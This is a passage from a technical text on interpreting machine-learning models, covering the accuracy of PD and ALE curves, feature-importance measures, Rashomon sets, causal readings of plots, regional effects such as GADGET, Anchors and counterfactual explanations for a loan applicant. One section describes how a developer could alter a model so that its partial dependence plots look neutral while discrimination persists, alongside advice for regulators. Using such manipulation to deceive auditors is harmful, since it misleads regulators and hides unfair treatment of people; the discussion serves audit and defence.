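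An ALE plot for a pair of features is easy to misread because it leaves out each feature's separate effect. In Apley's census model, the plotted value for age and working hours falls by 0.5 for 75-year-olds as hours rise from 35 to 80 a week, which looks as though long hours reduce their predicted chance of a high income. With the separate effect of hours included, the prediction rises by about 0.6.

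### How accurate are the curves?

The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) gives the usual advice, which is to use PD and ICE when the features are independent and ALE when they are correlated. Recent tests mostly support this, with some complications.

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, simulated data from known functions, fitted models, and compared each model's curves with the same curves for the true function. One function had two interacting features with a correlation of 0.9. For well-tuned boosted trees trained on 1,250 cases, the first feature's curve had a mean squared error of 0.281 with PD and 0.016 with ALE. For a tuned GAM with pair terms, the errors were 0.005 and 0.002. The GAM probably did better because it had roughly the right form and so extrapolated well, which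 trees can't do. The risk of error in a PD plot therefore depends on the type of model as well as the correlations.

Heiß and colleagues also compared computing these curves on training data with computing them on held-out data. In their simulations, the bias from using training data was negligible, and having more cases mattered more, although held-out data is cleaner in theory. Holding out a fifth of the data for the curve raised the boosted trees' ALE error from 0.016 to 0.047, while the PD error rose only to 0.301. The ALE error grew more because ALE divides the cases among bins. For overfitted models, the best choice was often cross-validation, which fits several models on different parts of the data and averages their curves. The simulations used few features and only two types of model, so these results may not hold for datasets with many features.

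Another test favoured PD. Baniecki and colleagues added random noise, layer by layer, to the weights of small neural networks trained on six datasets. The PD curves changed considerably, as they should when the model changes. The ALE curves often changed much less. A curve that hardly changes when the model is scrambled can't be describing it very closely, so this result counts against ALE, although the test covered only neural networks and the derivative-based version of the method.

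It makes sense to draw both curves. *TWICE* (2026), a study of wages, draws both because age and years of service are correlated in its data. If the curves agree, extrapolation probably has little effect on them. Where they differ, the ICE curves may show which cases cause the difference.

### Plots that hide what a model does

The five-case model misleads readers unintentionally, but a developer could exploit the same weakness deliberately. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, modified models to behave differently only on unrealistic combinations of features. On car insurance claims and on criminal records, the modified models kept almost all of the original predictions, including any discrimination in them, while their PD plots for age and other features looked roughly neutral. The manipulation didn't require strong correlations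 between features. In a simulation where every pair of features had a correlation of 0.3, the modified model kept 92% of the original predictions.

According to Xin and colleagues, guidance for US state insurance regulators says that insurers that set prices with tree-based models should supply plots of how each feature relates to the outcome. An insurer that wanted to hide its use of age could submit a partial dependence (PD) plot that was misleading even though it was computed correctly.

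Xin and colleagues suggest plotting every ICE curve, because the odd behaviour shows up in individual curves, just as the jumps of 10 show up in the rows of the five-case table. Plotting only the 10th and 90th percentiles of the curves hides most of this behaviour. They also advise regulators to check the correlations between features first, but that seems a weak safeguard, since their attack worked with correlations of 0.3. Their firmest advice is not to accept a PD plot as evidence that a model doesn't discriminate. ALE should be harder to manipulate in this way because it stays close to real cases, but it wouldn't help against someone who can tamper with the data.

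### Measuring importance

The importance measures below compare the model's loss with and without the information in a feature, so unlike SHAP scores, they depend on actual outcomes.

*Permutation importance* shuffles one column, so that each case gets somebody else's value, and runs the same model again:

$$\text{PFI}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\bigl(y_i, f(\tilde{x}_{ij}, x_{i,-j})\bigr) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\bigl(y_i, f(x_i)\bigr)$$

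Here L is the loss, y_i is the outcome and x̃_ij is the shuffled value. Analysts usually average over several shuffles. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) calls this quantity *model reliance* and notes that it can also be a ratio of the two losses.

Shuffling creates impossible cases, just as PD does. *Conditional permutation importance* avoids them by shuffling only the part of a feature that the other features can't predict. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) describes a common way to do it. The analyst trains a second model to predict debt from income, then shuffles its residuals among the applicants. Suppose people who earn 40 owe 8 on average. Ana earns 40 and owes 15, so her residual is 7. If the shuffle gives her a residual of −3 instead, her new debt is 8 − 3 = 5, which is believable for someone with her income.

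*Leave-one-covariate-out* importance (LOCO) removes the column altogether, trains a new model f₋ⱼ without it, and compares the two on test data, as in this definition from *Semi-knockoffs* (2026):

$$\text{LOCO}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Bigl[L\bigl(y_i, f_{-j}(x_{i,-j})\bigr) - L\bigl(y_i, f(x_i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The last measure, *SAGE* (Shapley additive global importance), applies the Shapley formula from SHAP to accuracy instead of to a single prediction. It redefines v(S), which in SHAP is the expected prediction, as the reduction in loss when the model is given only the features in S, compared with always predicting the average. The formula then divides the total reduction among the features. *Marginal* SAGE fills in the features outside S at random from the data, while *conditional* SAGE fills them in with values that fit those of the features in S.

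These measures can give completely different results for the same model. In the earlier example of five cases with x₁ = x₂, suppose the outcome is y = x₁ and the model uses only the first column, f = x₁. The model makes no errors, while always predicting the average, 0.5, would give a squared error of 0.125.

| Measure | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance, averaged over all shuffles | 0.25 | 0 |
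| Conditional permutation importance | 0 | 0 |
| Leave out and refit (LOCO) | 0 | 0 |
| Fit a model on this column alone | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| SAGE, marginal version | 0.125 | 0 |
| SAGE, conditional version | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

Shuffling the first column, x₁, makes this model's predictions much worse, so its permutation importance is high, at 0.25. Dropping the column and refitting gives an importance of zero, because the new model can use the second column, x₂, instead. Conditional permutation also gives zero, since x₂ predicts x₁ exactly and leaves no residual to shuffle. Permutation importance is the right measure for an engineer who worries that a sensor might fail in a running system. A lender who wants to stop collecting a feature should use the result from refitting, which applies only if the lender drops one column and keeps the other.

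The names of the two SAGE versions are confusing. The conditional version gives the second column half the credit even though the model ignores it, because the column contains information about the outcome. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out that the value function behind conditional SAGE, applied to a single feature, can only test whether the feature is related to the outcome by itself. Statisticians call that a *marginal* relationship, even though this version of SAGE is called "conditional".

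### Which claims can importance support?

Scientists often want to learn about the world rather than about a model. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) explains which conclusions about the data each measure supports, and under what conditions. Its example is a doctor with several biomarkers for a disease. A marker may be related to the disease on its own, or it may add information beyond all the other markers, or beyond a few that are cheap to measure. Each score can establish at most one of these.

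| Claim about the data | Evidence that supports it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is related to the outcome by itself | A model on this feature alone beats the average prediction | The model fits as well as possible |
| The same claim | Permutation importance isn't zero | Among cases with the same outcome, the feature is independent of all the others |
| The feature adds information beyond all the others | Conditional permutation importance isn't zero | None, if the shuffling preserves the links between features |
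| The same claim | LOCO isn't zero | Both models fit as well as possible |
| The feature adds information beyond a chosen group | Adding it to a model of that group lowers the loss | Both models fit as well as possible |

Permutation importance, the best known of these measures, performs worst. The condition it needs seldom holds, and without it a useless feature can look important. Ewald and colleagues prove this with a model that computes x₁ − x₂ when the two features are identical and unrelated to the outcome. The difference is always zero, so the features don't affect any real prediction. When x₁ is shuffled, the features no longer cancel, and the loss rises from 1 to 3, which gives x₁ an importance of 2.

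The same thing happened unintentionally in a simulation. A linear model with pairwise interaction terms, which explained 99.7% of the variance in its test data, had learned the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂ for two nearly identical features that were unrelated to the outcome. Permutation importance rated both features as relevant, while conditional permutation and LOCO correctly assigned them no importance.

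A score of zero is even harder to interpret. A feature might affect only how widely outcomes vary and not their average. A model that minimizes squared error won't use such a feature, so its importance is zero even though it is related to the outcome. Ewald and colleagues show that a zero score can rule out a relationship only if the model is the best possible one and the loss is cross-entropy, which scores predicted probabilities. Permutation importance also requires the features to be independent.

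Most applications cannot meet these conditions. Ewald and colleagues analyse a random forest that predicts daily bike rentals from features such as temperature and season, and find that permutation importance and LOCO rank the features differently. They conclude that the features with high LOCO scores each add information that the other features lack. This is plausible, but according to their own table, the conclusion holds only if the models fitted with and without the feature are both as good as possible, and a random forest on default settings is unlikely to meet that condition.

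### How uncertain are the scores?

Importance scores should come from held-out data, though effect curves can safely use training data. An overfitted model has memorized noise, so shuffling a column of pure noise increases its loss on the training cases and makes the column look important. Ewald and colleagues cite an experiment where this happened.

More test data won't correct the errors caused by a poor model, however. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) proves that the error in a LOCO score depends mainly on how far the full model and the model refitted without the feature fall short of the best possible ones. If the full model's loss is 0.02 above its minimum and the refitted model's is 0.05 above its own, LOCO overstates the feature's importance by 0.03, however large the test set is. SAGE has the same problem, with the errors summed over every subset of features. The paper's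 remedy is to combine several models into a more accurate one and compute importance once, instead of averaging the scores of weaker models.

Analysts can estimate some of the uncertainty in importance scores by retraining the model on resampled data and recording how much the scores vary. Another technique, PIMP, shuffles the outcomes, retrains the model and recomputes the scores. Because the shuffled outcomes are random, these scores show how important a feature can look by chance. Testing many features also produces more false alarms. If a dataset had 46 useless features, a test with a 5% error rate would flag two or three of them on average.

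Features that add nothing are the hardest to test statistically. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* explains that the usual theory for confidence intervals breaks down when the true importance is zero, for both LOCO and conditional permutation. One workaround calculates the two losses on separate parts of the data, which wastes some of it. *Semi-knockoffs* proposes a test whose guarantees hold for finite samples.

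### Importance across all good models

Even a perfectly measured score describes only one model, and the Rashomon set may contain many others that predict as well. *Model class reliance* (MCR), which *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) introduced, is the range of a feature's importance over that set:

$$\text{MCR}_-(j) = \min_{m \in R(\varepsilon)} \text{PFI}_j(m), \qquad \text{MCR}_+(j) = \max_{m \in R(\varepsilon)} \text{PFI}_j(m)$$

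The original definition of the set uses a reference model instead of the best one. For instance, a hospital could take the flowchart its emergency room already uses and consider every model that predicts nearly as well or better. Every good model relies on the feature if the lower end of the range is high, and none does if the upper end is low.

With the two identical columns, any model of the form a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂ predicts the outcome perfectly. The permutation importance of x₁ is 0.25a², so MCR runs from 0 to 0.25 if a is limited to values from 0 to 1. The range depends on which models the analyst admits. If a = 2 is allowed, the model 2x₁ − x₂ is just as accurate, and x₁ has an importance of 1.

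The lower end is 0 for both columns, but leaving out both and refitting raises the loss from 0 to 0.125, so a lower end of 0 for each doesn't mean that both can be dropped. Analysts who think features may substitute for one another should therefore also measure them as a group. *Variable Importance Clouds* plots every good model as a point, with one coordinate for its reliance on each feature, which shows whether models that rely less on one feature rely more on another.

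According to *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022), earlier methods could calculate the lower end of a feature's importance range only for certain linear models. The paper's algorithm lists every good sparse tree, so an analyst can compute the feature's importance in each tree and take the lowest and highest values. The range may still change with newly collected data. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) finds existing importance measures over the Rashomon set unstable and replaces the single range with a distribution and confidence intervals.

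### From prediction to cause

These curves and scores describe how a model's predictions or accuracy change when somebody edits its inputs. Without further assumptions, none of them gives a causal effect in the world, however accurate the estimates are. For example, they can show how a prediction changes when somebody edits a debt figure in a spreadsheet, but not what would happen if the borrower paid off the debt. Ewald and colleagues note that a symptom can be an excellent predictor of a disease even though treating the symptom does not cure the disease.

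A PD plot can sometimes be interpreted causally. Xin and colleagues cite Zhao and Hastie (2021), who showed that PD estimates the causal effect of a feature if the other features meet the *back-door criterion*. Roughly, the other features must account for every common cause of the feature and the outcome, and must not include anything the feature affects. The model must also be accurate, including on the artificial combinations of feature values used to compute the plot.

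That is a strong assumption for the lender's data. Losing a job can push people into debt and also stop them repaying a loan. If the lender doesn't record job losses, a PD plot for debt will include some of their effect and exaggerate how much paying off debt would help. Adding more columns can make the estimate worse. Heavy debt leads to missed payments, and if the model includes missed payments as a feature, the plot holds them fixed while debt changes and leaves out part of the harm that debt does.

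## Does one explanation hold for every segment of the data?

A feature can affect almost every prediction a model makes and still have a flat partial dependence (PD) plot. For example, a model might return x₁ when x₂ = 1 and −x₁ when x₂ = 0. Suppose half the cases fall in each group, and x₁ ranges evenly from −1 to 1 in both. Raising x₁ raises the prediction in the first group and lowers it by the same amount in the second, so the PD plot for x₁ is a flat line at zero. Separate PD plots for the two groups are straight lines with slopes of +1 and −1.

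Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, call this problem *aggregation bias*. In one of their examples, a model predicts hourly bike rentals. Its predictions peak at rush hour on working days but follow nearly the opposite pattern on other days, so the average curve for the hour of day describes neither pattern.

The obvious remedy is to draw a separate curve for each *segment*, a subset of cases that people can describe in words or by feature values. Finding the right segments is hard. ICE curves would show that the curve rises for some cases and falls for others, but not that x₂ is the reason.

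### Detecting interactions

Aggregation bias comes from *interactions*, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, proposed a measure of their strength, now known as Friedman's H-statistic. It compares the PD function of two features together with the sum of their separate PD functions:

$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \bigl[\text{PD}_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik}) - \text{PD}_j(x_{ij}) - \text{PD}_k(x_{ik})\bigr]^2}{\sum_i \text{PD}_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik})^2}$$

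Each PD function is first shifted to average zero. H² is 0 if the two features don't interact. In the example, the separate PD plots for x₁ and x₂ are both flat, so the interaction accounts for all the variation and H² is 1.

H² is hard to interpret on its own. If x₁ ran from 0 to 2 instead, the slopes would still be +1 and −1, but H² would be only 0.25. Predictions would then average 1 in one group and −1 in the other, and the formula counts that difference as a separate effect of x₂. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes that nobody has established what counts as a strong interaction, and that H can exceed 1.

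H can also be high for features that hardly matter. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) explains that the top and bottom of the fraction are both close to zero for such features, which makes the ratio unstable. In a test reported in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018), H failed to detect the real interaction and was highest for two pairs of features with no influence on the outcome. Friedman and Popescu had suggested dividing by the variance of all the model's predictions, a partial fix that gives unimportant pairs low scores.

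They also proposed a way to check whether an H value could have arisen by chance. The analyst fits a model without interactions, shuffles its residuals and adds them back to its predictions, which creates artificial outcomes with no interactions. Training the full model on many such datasets shows how large H gets by chance.

### How GADGET finds segments

H shows that two features interact, but not where to divide the data. GADGET (generalized additive decomposition of global effects), which Herbinger and colleagues introduced, searches for the dividing lines. The analyst chooses which features to explain and which features the algorithm may split on. In its PD version, the algorithm works as follows:

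1. It computes an ICE curve for every case and shifts each curve to average zero. This removes differences in height, which come from the separate effects of other features, and leaves only differences in shape.
2. It measures how far the curves lie from their average at each value v on a grid, and adds up the squared distances.
3. It tries every allowed feature and cut point, and computes the same total for the two regions that each split would create.
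4. It keeps the split with the lowest total and repeats the search inside each region. It stops when the improvement becomes small or a region has too few cases.

The quantity in the second step is

$$R_j(A) = \sum_{v} \sum_{i \in A} \bigl[h_{ij}(v) - \bar{h}_{jA}(v)\bigr]^2$$

where A is a region, h_ij is the shifted curve of case i for feature j, and h̄_jA is the average of those curves in the region. In the opening example, the curves at x₁ = 1 have the value 1 for half the cases and −1 for the other half. Their average is 0, so the mean squared deviation is 1. After a split on x₂, all the curves in a region are identical and the deviation is 0.

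| Candidate split | Mean squared deviation at x₁ = 1 |
|---|---|
| No split | 1 |
| An unrelated feature | 1 |
| x₁ above or below 0 | 0.25 |
| x₂ = 1 or x₂ = 0 | 0 |

GADGET splits on x₂ because that completely removes the divergence between the curves. Splitting on x₁ itself would reduce it slightly, since the curves diverge less over half the range.

Herbinger and colleagues prove that enough splits will always bring the total to zero if the algorithm can split on every feature involved in the interactions, but this can take a great many regions. Suppose x₂ also ranged evenly from −1 to 1 and the model returned x₁ × x₂. The deviation at x₁ = 1 would be 1/3 before any split, 1/12 with two regions and 1/48 with four. It would reach zero only when all the cases in each region had the same x₂. GADGET is much better suited to effects that change abruptly.

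### How well does it work?

The first test resembled the opening example. The slope of x₁ was 3 when another feature was positive and −3 otherwise, and a neural network learned this from 500 cases. GADGET split the data once, at −0.003, close to the true boundary of 0. This split removed 98.6% of the variation among the curves for x₁.

Correlated features make it harder to find the right feature to split on. In 30 runs, GADGET always split first on the right feature when that feature's correlation with x₁ was 0.7 or less. At 0.9, the PD version chose the wrong feature in 30% of runs when explaining the neural network, while a version based on ALE, which avoids extrapolation, never did.

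GADGET can also use SHAP scores, but these weaken interactions by sharing them among the features involved. In the opening example, SHAP scores for x₁ would have slopes of only +0.5 and −0.5. In a simulation with nested interactions among five features, the SHAP version went beyond its first split in about 10% of runs on boosted trees, against about 90% for the PD version. Recalculating the SHAP scores inside each new region raised the SHAP version's rate to 87% but required more computation.

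COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Herbinger and colleagues trained their own model to imitate it, using the risk categories of 3,373 defendants, so their findings describe the imitation model and not COMPAS itself. On average, the predicted risk was only slightly higher for African-American defendants than for white ones. GADGET then divided the data by age and number of prior crimes into four regions, which removed 86% of the variation among the curves. The differences by ethnicity and gender looked especially large among people over 32 with more prior crimes and people under 32 with fewer. An auditor who saw only the global plots could have missed how large the differences were in these groups.

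Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) show in *GRANITE* that GADGET and several related methods all look for regions where two kinds of explanation, such as ICE and PD curves, agree. They found regions in the bike training data and checked them on held-out cases. Depending on the model, 26% to 30% of the disagreement remained after one split, and only 3% to 4% after three levels of splits. But three levels can produce eight regions, which with ten features means up to 80 curves to read.

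Their method can also reduce disagreements caused by correlated features. After three levels of splits chosen for this purpose, the difference between permutation importance and its conditional version fell to 2% to 5% of its original size, because the features were nearly uncorrelated within each region.

### Software for regional effects

*Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) describes a Python package that draws regional versions of PD, ALE and SHAP plots and reports how much of the variance in a model's predictions the curves reproduce. For a neural network trained on the bike data, one curve per feature reproduced 70.3%, and adding regional curves raised this to 90.2%.

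The package keeps a split only if it adds at least one percentage point. Splitting the curve for hour, mainly by working day, added 18.7 points. Splitting the effect of working day by hour would have added 5.5 points on its own, but it added nothing after the first split because both splits describe the same interaction. Dropping the second split saves readers from studying the same pattern twice. Gkolemis and colleagues say that a user who studies the resulting curves understands 90.2% of the model's behaviour. That is too generous, because the figure measures how well the curves reproduce the model's predictions, and a user could still misunderstand the curves.

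There were few alternatives in a July 2026 comparison of packages. PyFD could find regions for PD and SHAP plots, and GADGET was available only as research code in R. DALEX could draw separate PD plots for user-defined groups.

### Three ways to form segments

A lender might already report its results by region, product or age band, and could draw a separate curve for each segment. These segments mean something to the people who use them, and they can't be artefacts of a search because nobody searched the data for them. But they can easily fail to separate cases where the feature has different effects. In the opening example, splitting the data by a feature unrelated to x₂ would give two flat lines instead of one. The ICE curves can be used to detect this problem, because they would still slope in different directions within each segment.

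Methods like GADGET learn the segments from the effect curves. They can find divisions that nobody thought of, and they describe each segment with a simple rule such as "working day" or "over 32". But an audit often has to cover a particular group. If a regulator asks how a model treats older applicants, the lender needs to report on older applicants, even if the algorithm would split on income instead.

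A third approach clusters cases that have similar local explanations. VINE does this with ICE curves and CohEx with SHAP scores. The clusters may have no simple description, in which case they aren't segments in the sense used here. An analyst can train a small decision tree to describe them, but the tree may put some cases in the wrong cluster.

Faults in the explanations also carry over to the clusters built from them. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, prove that SHAP can give credit to features that have no effect in the region where a case lies. Suppose a lender scores employees by income and retirees by savings, both measured as differences from the average. Half the applicants are employees, and the features are independent. An employee with an income of 2 and savings of 4 gets a score of 2. SHAP gives income 1.5, savings 1 and employment status −0.5, although changing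 this person's savings would not change the score. Savings get credit because SHAP also averages over combinations in which the applicant's employment status is unknown.

Amoukou and Brunel propose clustering cases by their LOCO scores instead. Their method, R-LOCO, calculates a separate score for each case and feature, groups cases with similar scores, and gives every member of a group the group's average scores. A new case joins the group whose members it most resembles in its original features. This step is a weak point, because cases with similar LOCO scores may not have similar features.

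### When a segment is only noise

Any method that searches through many possible splits will find some that look good by chance. Suppose a region of the opening example contains only four cases, two with rising curves and two with falling ones. A random yes-or-no feature has a 1 in 8 chance of separating them perfectly. With ten such features, the chance that at least one does is 74%. If the region had 20 cases, the chance with ten features would be about 1 in 50,000, which is why these algorithms set a minimum region size. Herbinger and colleagues used 40 cases in most of their simulations.

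They also propose a test called PINT to decide which features GADGET should consider. Like PIMP, it shuffles the outcomes and retrains the model, but it records how much the ICE curves for each feature vary instead of how important the feature looks. A feature passes if its curves in the actual model vary more than in 95% of the shuffled runs. In one simulation, a feature that didn't interact with anything was almost a copy of one that did. GADGET sometimes split on the copy, but not when PINT screened the features first.

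PINT can be too strict. On the bike data it rejected temperature, but letting GADGET split on temperature reduced the remaining variation in the curves for hour by a further 15%.

The description of a segment can be unstable even when the segment is real. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) points out that if two features are strongly correlated, the algorithm may split the data on either one. A lender could get a segment defined by low income from one sample and a segment defined by postcode from the next, even though both contain nearly the same applicants. A regulator would probably react very differently to the two descriptions.

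Drawing the final curves on held-out cases guards against chance splits, but it doesn't show whether another equally accurate model would have the same segments. To check that, the analyst has to retrain the model and repeat the search. Even a segment that reappears may reflect an interaction that isn't real. Friedman and Popescu warned that accurate models can learn false interactions from correlated features.

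### Anchors

GADGET divides all the data into segments. *Anchors*, by contrast, starts from one prediction and looks for a segment around it in which the model nearly always makes the same decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, designed it partly because their earlier method, LIME, doesn't show how far from a case its explanation still applies. An anchor is a rule A that the case x satisfies, with

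$$\text{precision}(A) = P\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } A\bigr) \ge \tau$$

where z is a randomly generated case and τ is a threshold such as 0.95. The rule's *coverage* is the share of all generated cases that satisfy it. Among rules that are precise enough, the method prefers those with the highest coverage.

The lender refused Ana, who has an income of 40 and a debt of 15. If 200 of 1,000 applicants owe 15 or more and the lender refuses 150 of them, the rule "debt is at least 15" has a coverage of 20% and a precision of 75%. Adding "income is at most 45" leaves 120 applicants. None of them can score above 45 − 2 × 15 = 15, so the lender refuses them all. The longer rule has a coverage of 12% and a precision of 100%, so it qualifies as an anchor. Ana can use it to see which conditions were enough for the lender to refuse her, but not what would get her approved.

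Checking every possible rule would take too long, so the algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It uses most of its model queries on the candidate rules that are hardest to tell apart, and stops when a rule meets the threshold with high confidence. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds this up by reusing rules from earlier explanations.

Ribeiro and colleagues found anchors that expose questionable models. One model predicted whether people released from prison would be rearrested. It predicted rearrest for one person, and the anchor was that he was male, black and unmarried, had one to five prior offences, and had not committed a crime against property. They concluded that the model would be unfair for bail decisions. The rule is a good reason to investigate, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because it shows only that these conditions together were enough for the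 prediction. A different rule without race might have been enough too.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that, for decision trees of unlimited depth, an anchor with a precision below 100%, such as 95%, reveals nothing about how the model behaves, because the tree can do anything in the remaining cases. Anchors are informative if their precision is 100% or if the depth of the tree is limited. *A Sea of Words* (2022) shows that the standard anchors software for text can leave a word out of the rule because the word occurs too often in the document.

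For images, Anchors divides the picture into patches and looks for a few that preserve the prediction when another image replaces the rest. These patches are regions of one input, not groups of cases. In computer vision, "segmentation" also means outlining objects by giving every pixel a label. Gipiškis (2025), in *Post-Hoc Explainable Semantic Image Segmentation*, studies how to explain models that do this, for example by covering one patch of the image at a time and recording how the outline changes. Such an explanation shows which parts of a picture affected an object's outline, but not whether the model works differently for different groups of pictures.

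### From one case to the whole input space

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, extend the idea behind Anchors from one prediction to all of them. They look for a small set K of features that largely determines the model's decisions, and score each set by

$$P\bigl(f(x) = f(z) \mid z_K = x_K\bigr)$$

where x and z are random cases that have the same values for the features in K. A score of 1 means that those features settle every decision.

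The opening example shows why this is hard. If x₁ can only be −1 or 1, the model's output is a yes-or-no decision. Two random cases get the same decision half the time, and so do two cases that share only x₁ or only x₂. Cases that share both features always get the same decision. A greedy search, which adds the most useful feature at each step, would gain nothing by adding either feature first. If a third feature had even a slight influence, the search would pick that one, and with a limit of two features it could never reach the right pair.

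Koriche and Bounia's algorithm avoids this by estimating the effects of combinations of features directly. With high probability, it returns a set whose score is within a chosen margin of the best possible. On neural networks it found the best set more often than a greedy search did, especially when larger sets were allowed. Its running time grows steeply with the size of the set, and the guarantee holds only for independent features with a limited number of values. A lender would have to group incomes and debts into bands before using it, and treat the two as independent even though they are related.

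## What would have to change for the model to decide otherwise?

A *counterfactual explanation* shows what would have got Ana the loan, which an anchor can't do. It is a changed version of her application that the model approves. For example, if she had the same income but owed 10 instead of 15, she would score 20 and get the loan.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell brought this idea into machine learning in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They thought European data protection law gave people no binding right to an explanation, though they were writing several years before a European court ruled on explanations of credit scores. They also thought companies had reasons to keep their algorithms private, such as protecting trade secrets. A lender can give Ana a counterfactual without revealing how its model works. She can use it to understand the refusal, plan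 her next application or contest the decision. If she really owes 10, she will see that her record contains a mistake.

### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter and colleagues look for a counterfactual x' of a case x by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

where y' is the desired prediction, d is a measure of distance and λ sets how much reaching y' matters compared with staying close to x. In practice the algorithm solves for x' with λ fixed, then raises λ and solves again until the prediction is close enough to y'.

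If d is squared Euclidean distance, y' is 20 and λ is 1, the best answer for Ana is an income of 41.7 and a debt of 11.7. That scores 18.3, so the lender would still refuse her. With λ = 10, the score is 19.8. As λ grows, the answer approaches an income of 42 and a debt of 11, which scores exactly 20. A search with y' set at the threshold will keep stopping just short of it, so it makes sense to set y' slightly higher.

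The answer also depends on how the lender measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes after dividing each one by the feature's typical spread:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of feature k's values from their median. Suppose it is 15 for income and 5 for debt.

| Change to Ana's application | Euclidean distance | Sum of changes | Sum of scaled changes |
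|---|---|---|---|
| Debt falls to 10 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Income rises to 50 | 10 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Income rises to 42, debt falls to 11 | 4.5 | 6 | 0.93 |

The smallest change that would alter the decision depends on the distance measure. With Euclidean distance, it is a small change to both features. With the plain sum, it is a change to the debt alone. With the scaled sum, it is a change to the income alone, because incomes vary more and a change of 10 therefore counts for less. Both sums change only one feature here, which makes the explanation easier to state.

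The counterfactuals show that either reducing Ana's debt by 5 or raising her income by 10 would be enough on its own to change the model's decision. Her SHAP scores for debt and income are equal, so they don't show that a smaller change in debt would be enough.

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For each student, they looked for changes to these inputs that would produce an average prediction. With plain Euclidean distance, some of the answers were absurd, including an earlier grade average of −1.6 and fractional values for race. With the scaled distance, and race restricted to its two recorded values, the answers became sensible. For example, one student with an exam score of 18.3 would have needed 34.9 to get an average prediction.

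For both Black students in the examples, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the network depended on race. The same network's counterfactuals for the white students did not change race. A counterfactual that doesn't mention race is therefore not evidence that the decision was independent of it.

### What makes a counterfactual good?

Later work added several requirements to reaching the target with a small change.

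| Criterion | Requirement | Example for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The model gives the changed case the desired output | Her new score is at least 20 |
| Proximity | The overall change is small | Her debt falls to 10, not to 0 |
| Sparsity | Few features change | Only her debt changes |
| Plausibility | The changed case resembles real cases with the desired output | Approved applicants with her income often owe that much |
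| Diversity | Several counterfactuals differ from one another | One lowers her debt, another raises her income |
| Actionability | The person could make the change | No counterfactual makes her younger |

These requirements conflict. The smallest Euclidean change for Ana involves two features, so it isn't the sparsest. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, give an example where sparsity conflicts with plausibility. A model values a house below £500,000, and increasing only the number of bedrooms takes the value above that figure. But the floor area is still typical of a cheaper house, so the result doesn't look like the houses the model values above £500,000.

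Requiring plausibility also reduces proximity. The nearest counterfactual lies at the threshold, where approved applicants may be rare. Suppose the debts of approved applicants with Ana's income follow a bell curve with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. A debt of 10 would be valid but unusual. If the lender accepts only counterfactuals with debts in the middle half of this distribution, Ana has to reduce her debt to about 7.3, repaying 7.7 instead of 5.

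Counterfactual explanations for images must be plausible. Researchers already knew how to make a classifier relabel an image by changing it so slightly that people can barely see the difference. Wachter and colleagues point out that finding such a change is the same calculation as finding a counterfactual. The altered image is valid and extremely close to the original, but it explains almost nothing to a person because it falls slightly outside the range of real images.

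### Four ways to search

The usual way to solve Wachter and colleagues' problem is *gradient search*. The algorithm starts from a random case, calculates which small changes would reduce the objective fastest, makes them and repeats. It can get stuck at an answer that is better only than similar ones, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several starting points and keep the best result. The method needs a model with a derivative, which rules out ensembles of trees, and it handles categorical variables badly, as the fractional values for race showed.

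**Diverse sets.** *DiCE* (diverse counterfactual explanations) searches for k counterfactuals at the same time. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, define its objective as

$$\arg\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} \ell\bigl(f(c_i), y'\bigr) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i} d(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det(K), \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + d(c_i, c_j)}$$

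The loss ℓ drops to zero once a counterfactual is safely past the threshold, so moving it further doesn't lower the loss. The determinant of K rewards variety. For two counterfactuals a distance d apart, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. If the distance is the average of the scaled changes, Ana's debt-only and income-only counterfactuals are 0.83 apart, and the determinant is 0.70. For the debt-only counterfactual and the mixed one (income 42, debt 11), it is only 0.27.

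After the search, DiCE can restore features that changed only slightly to their original values, as long as the new decision holds, so that fewer features change. Users can also hold a feature constant or limit its range.

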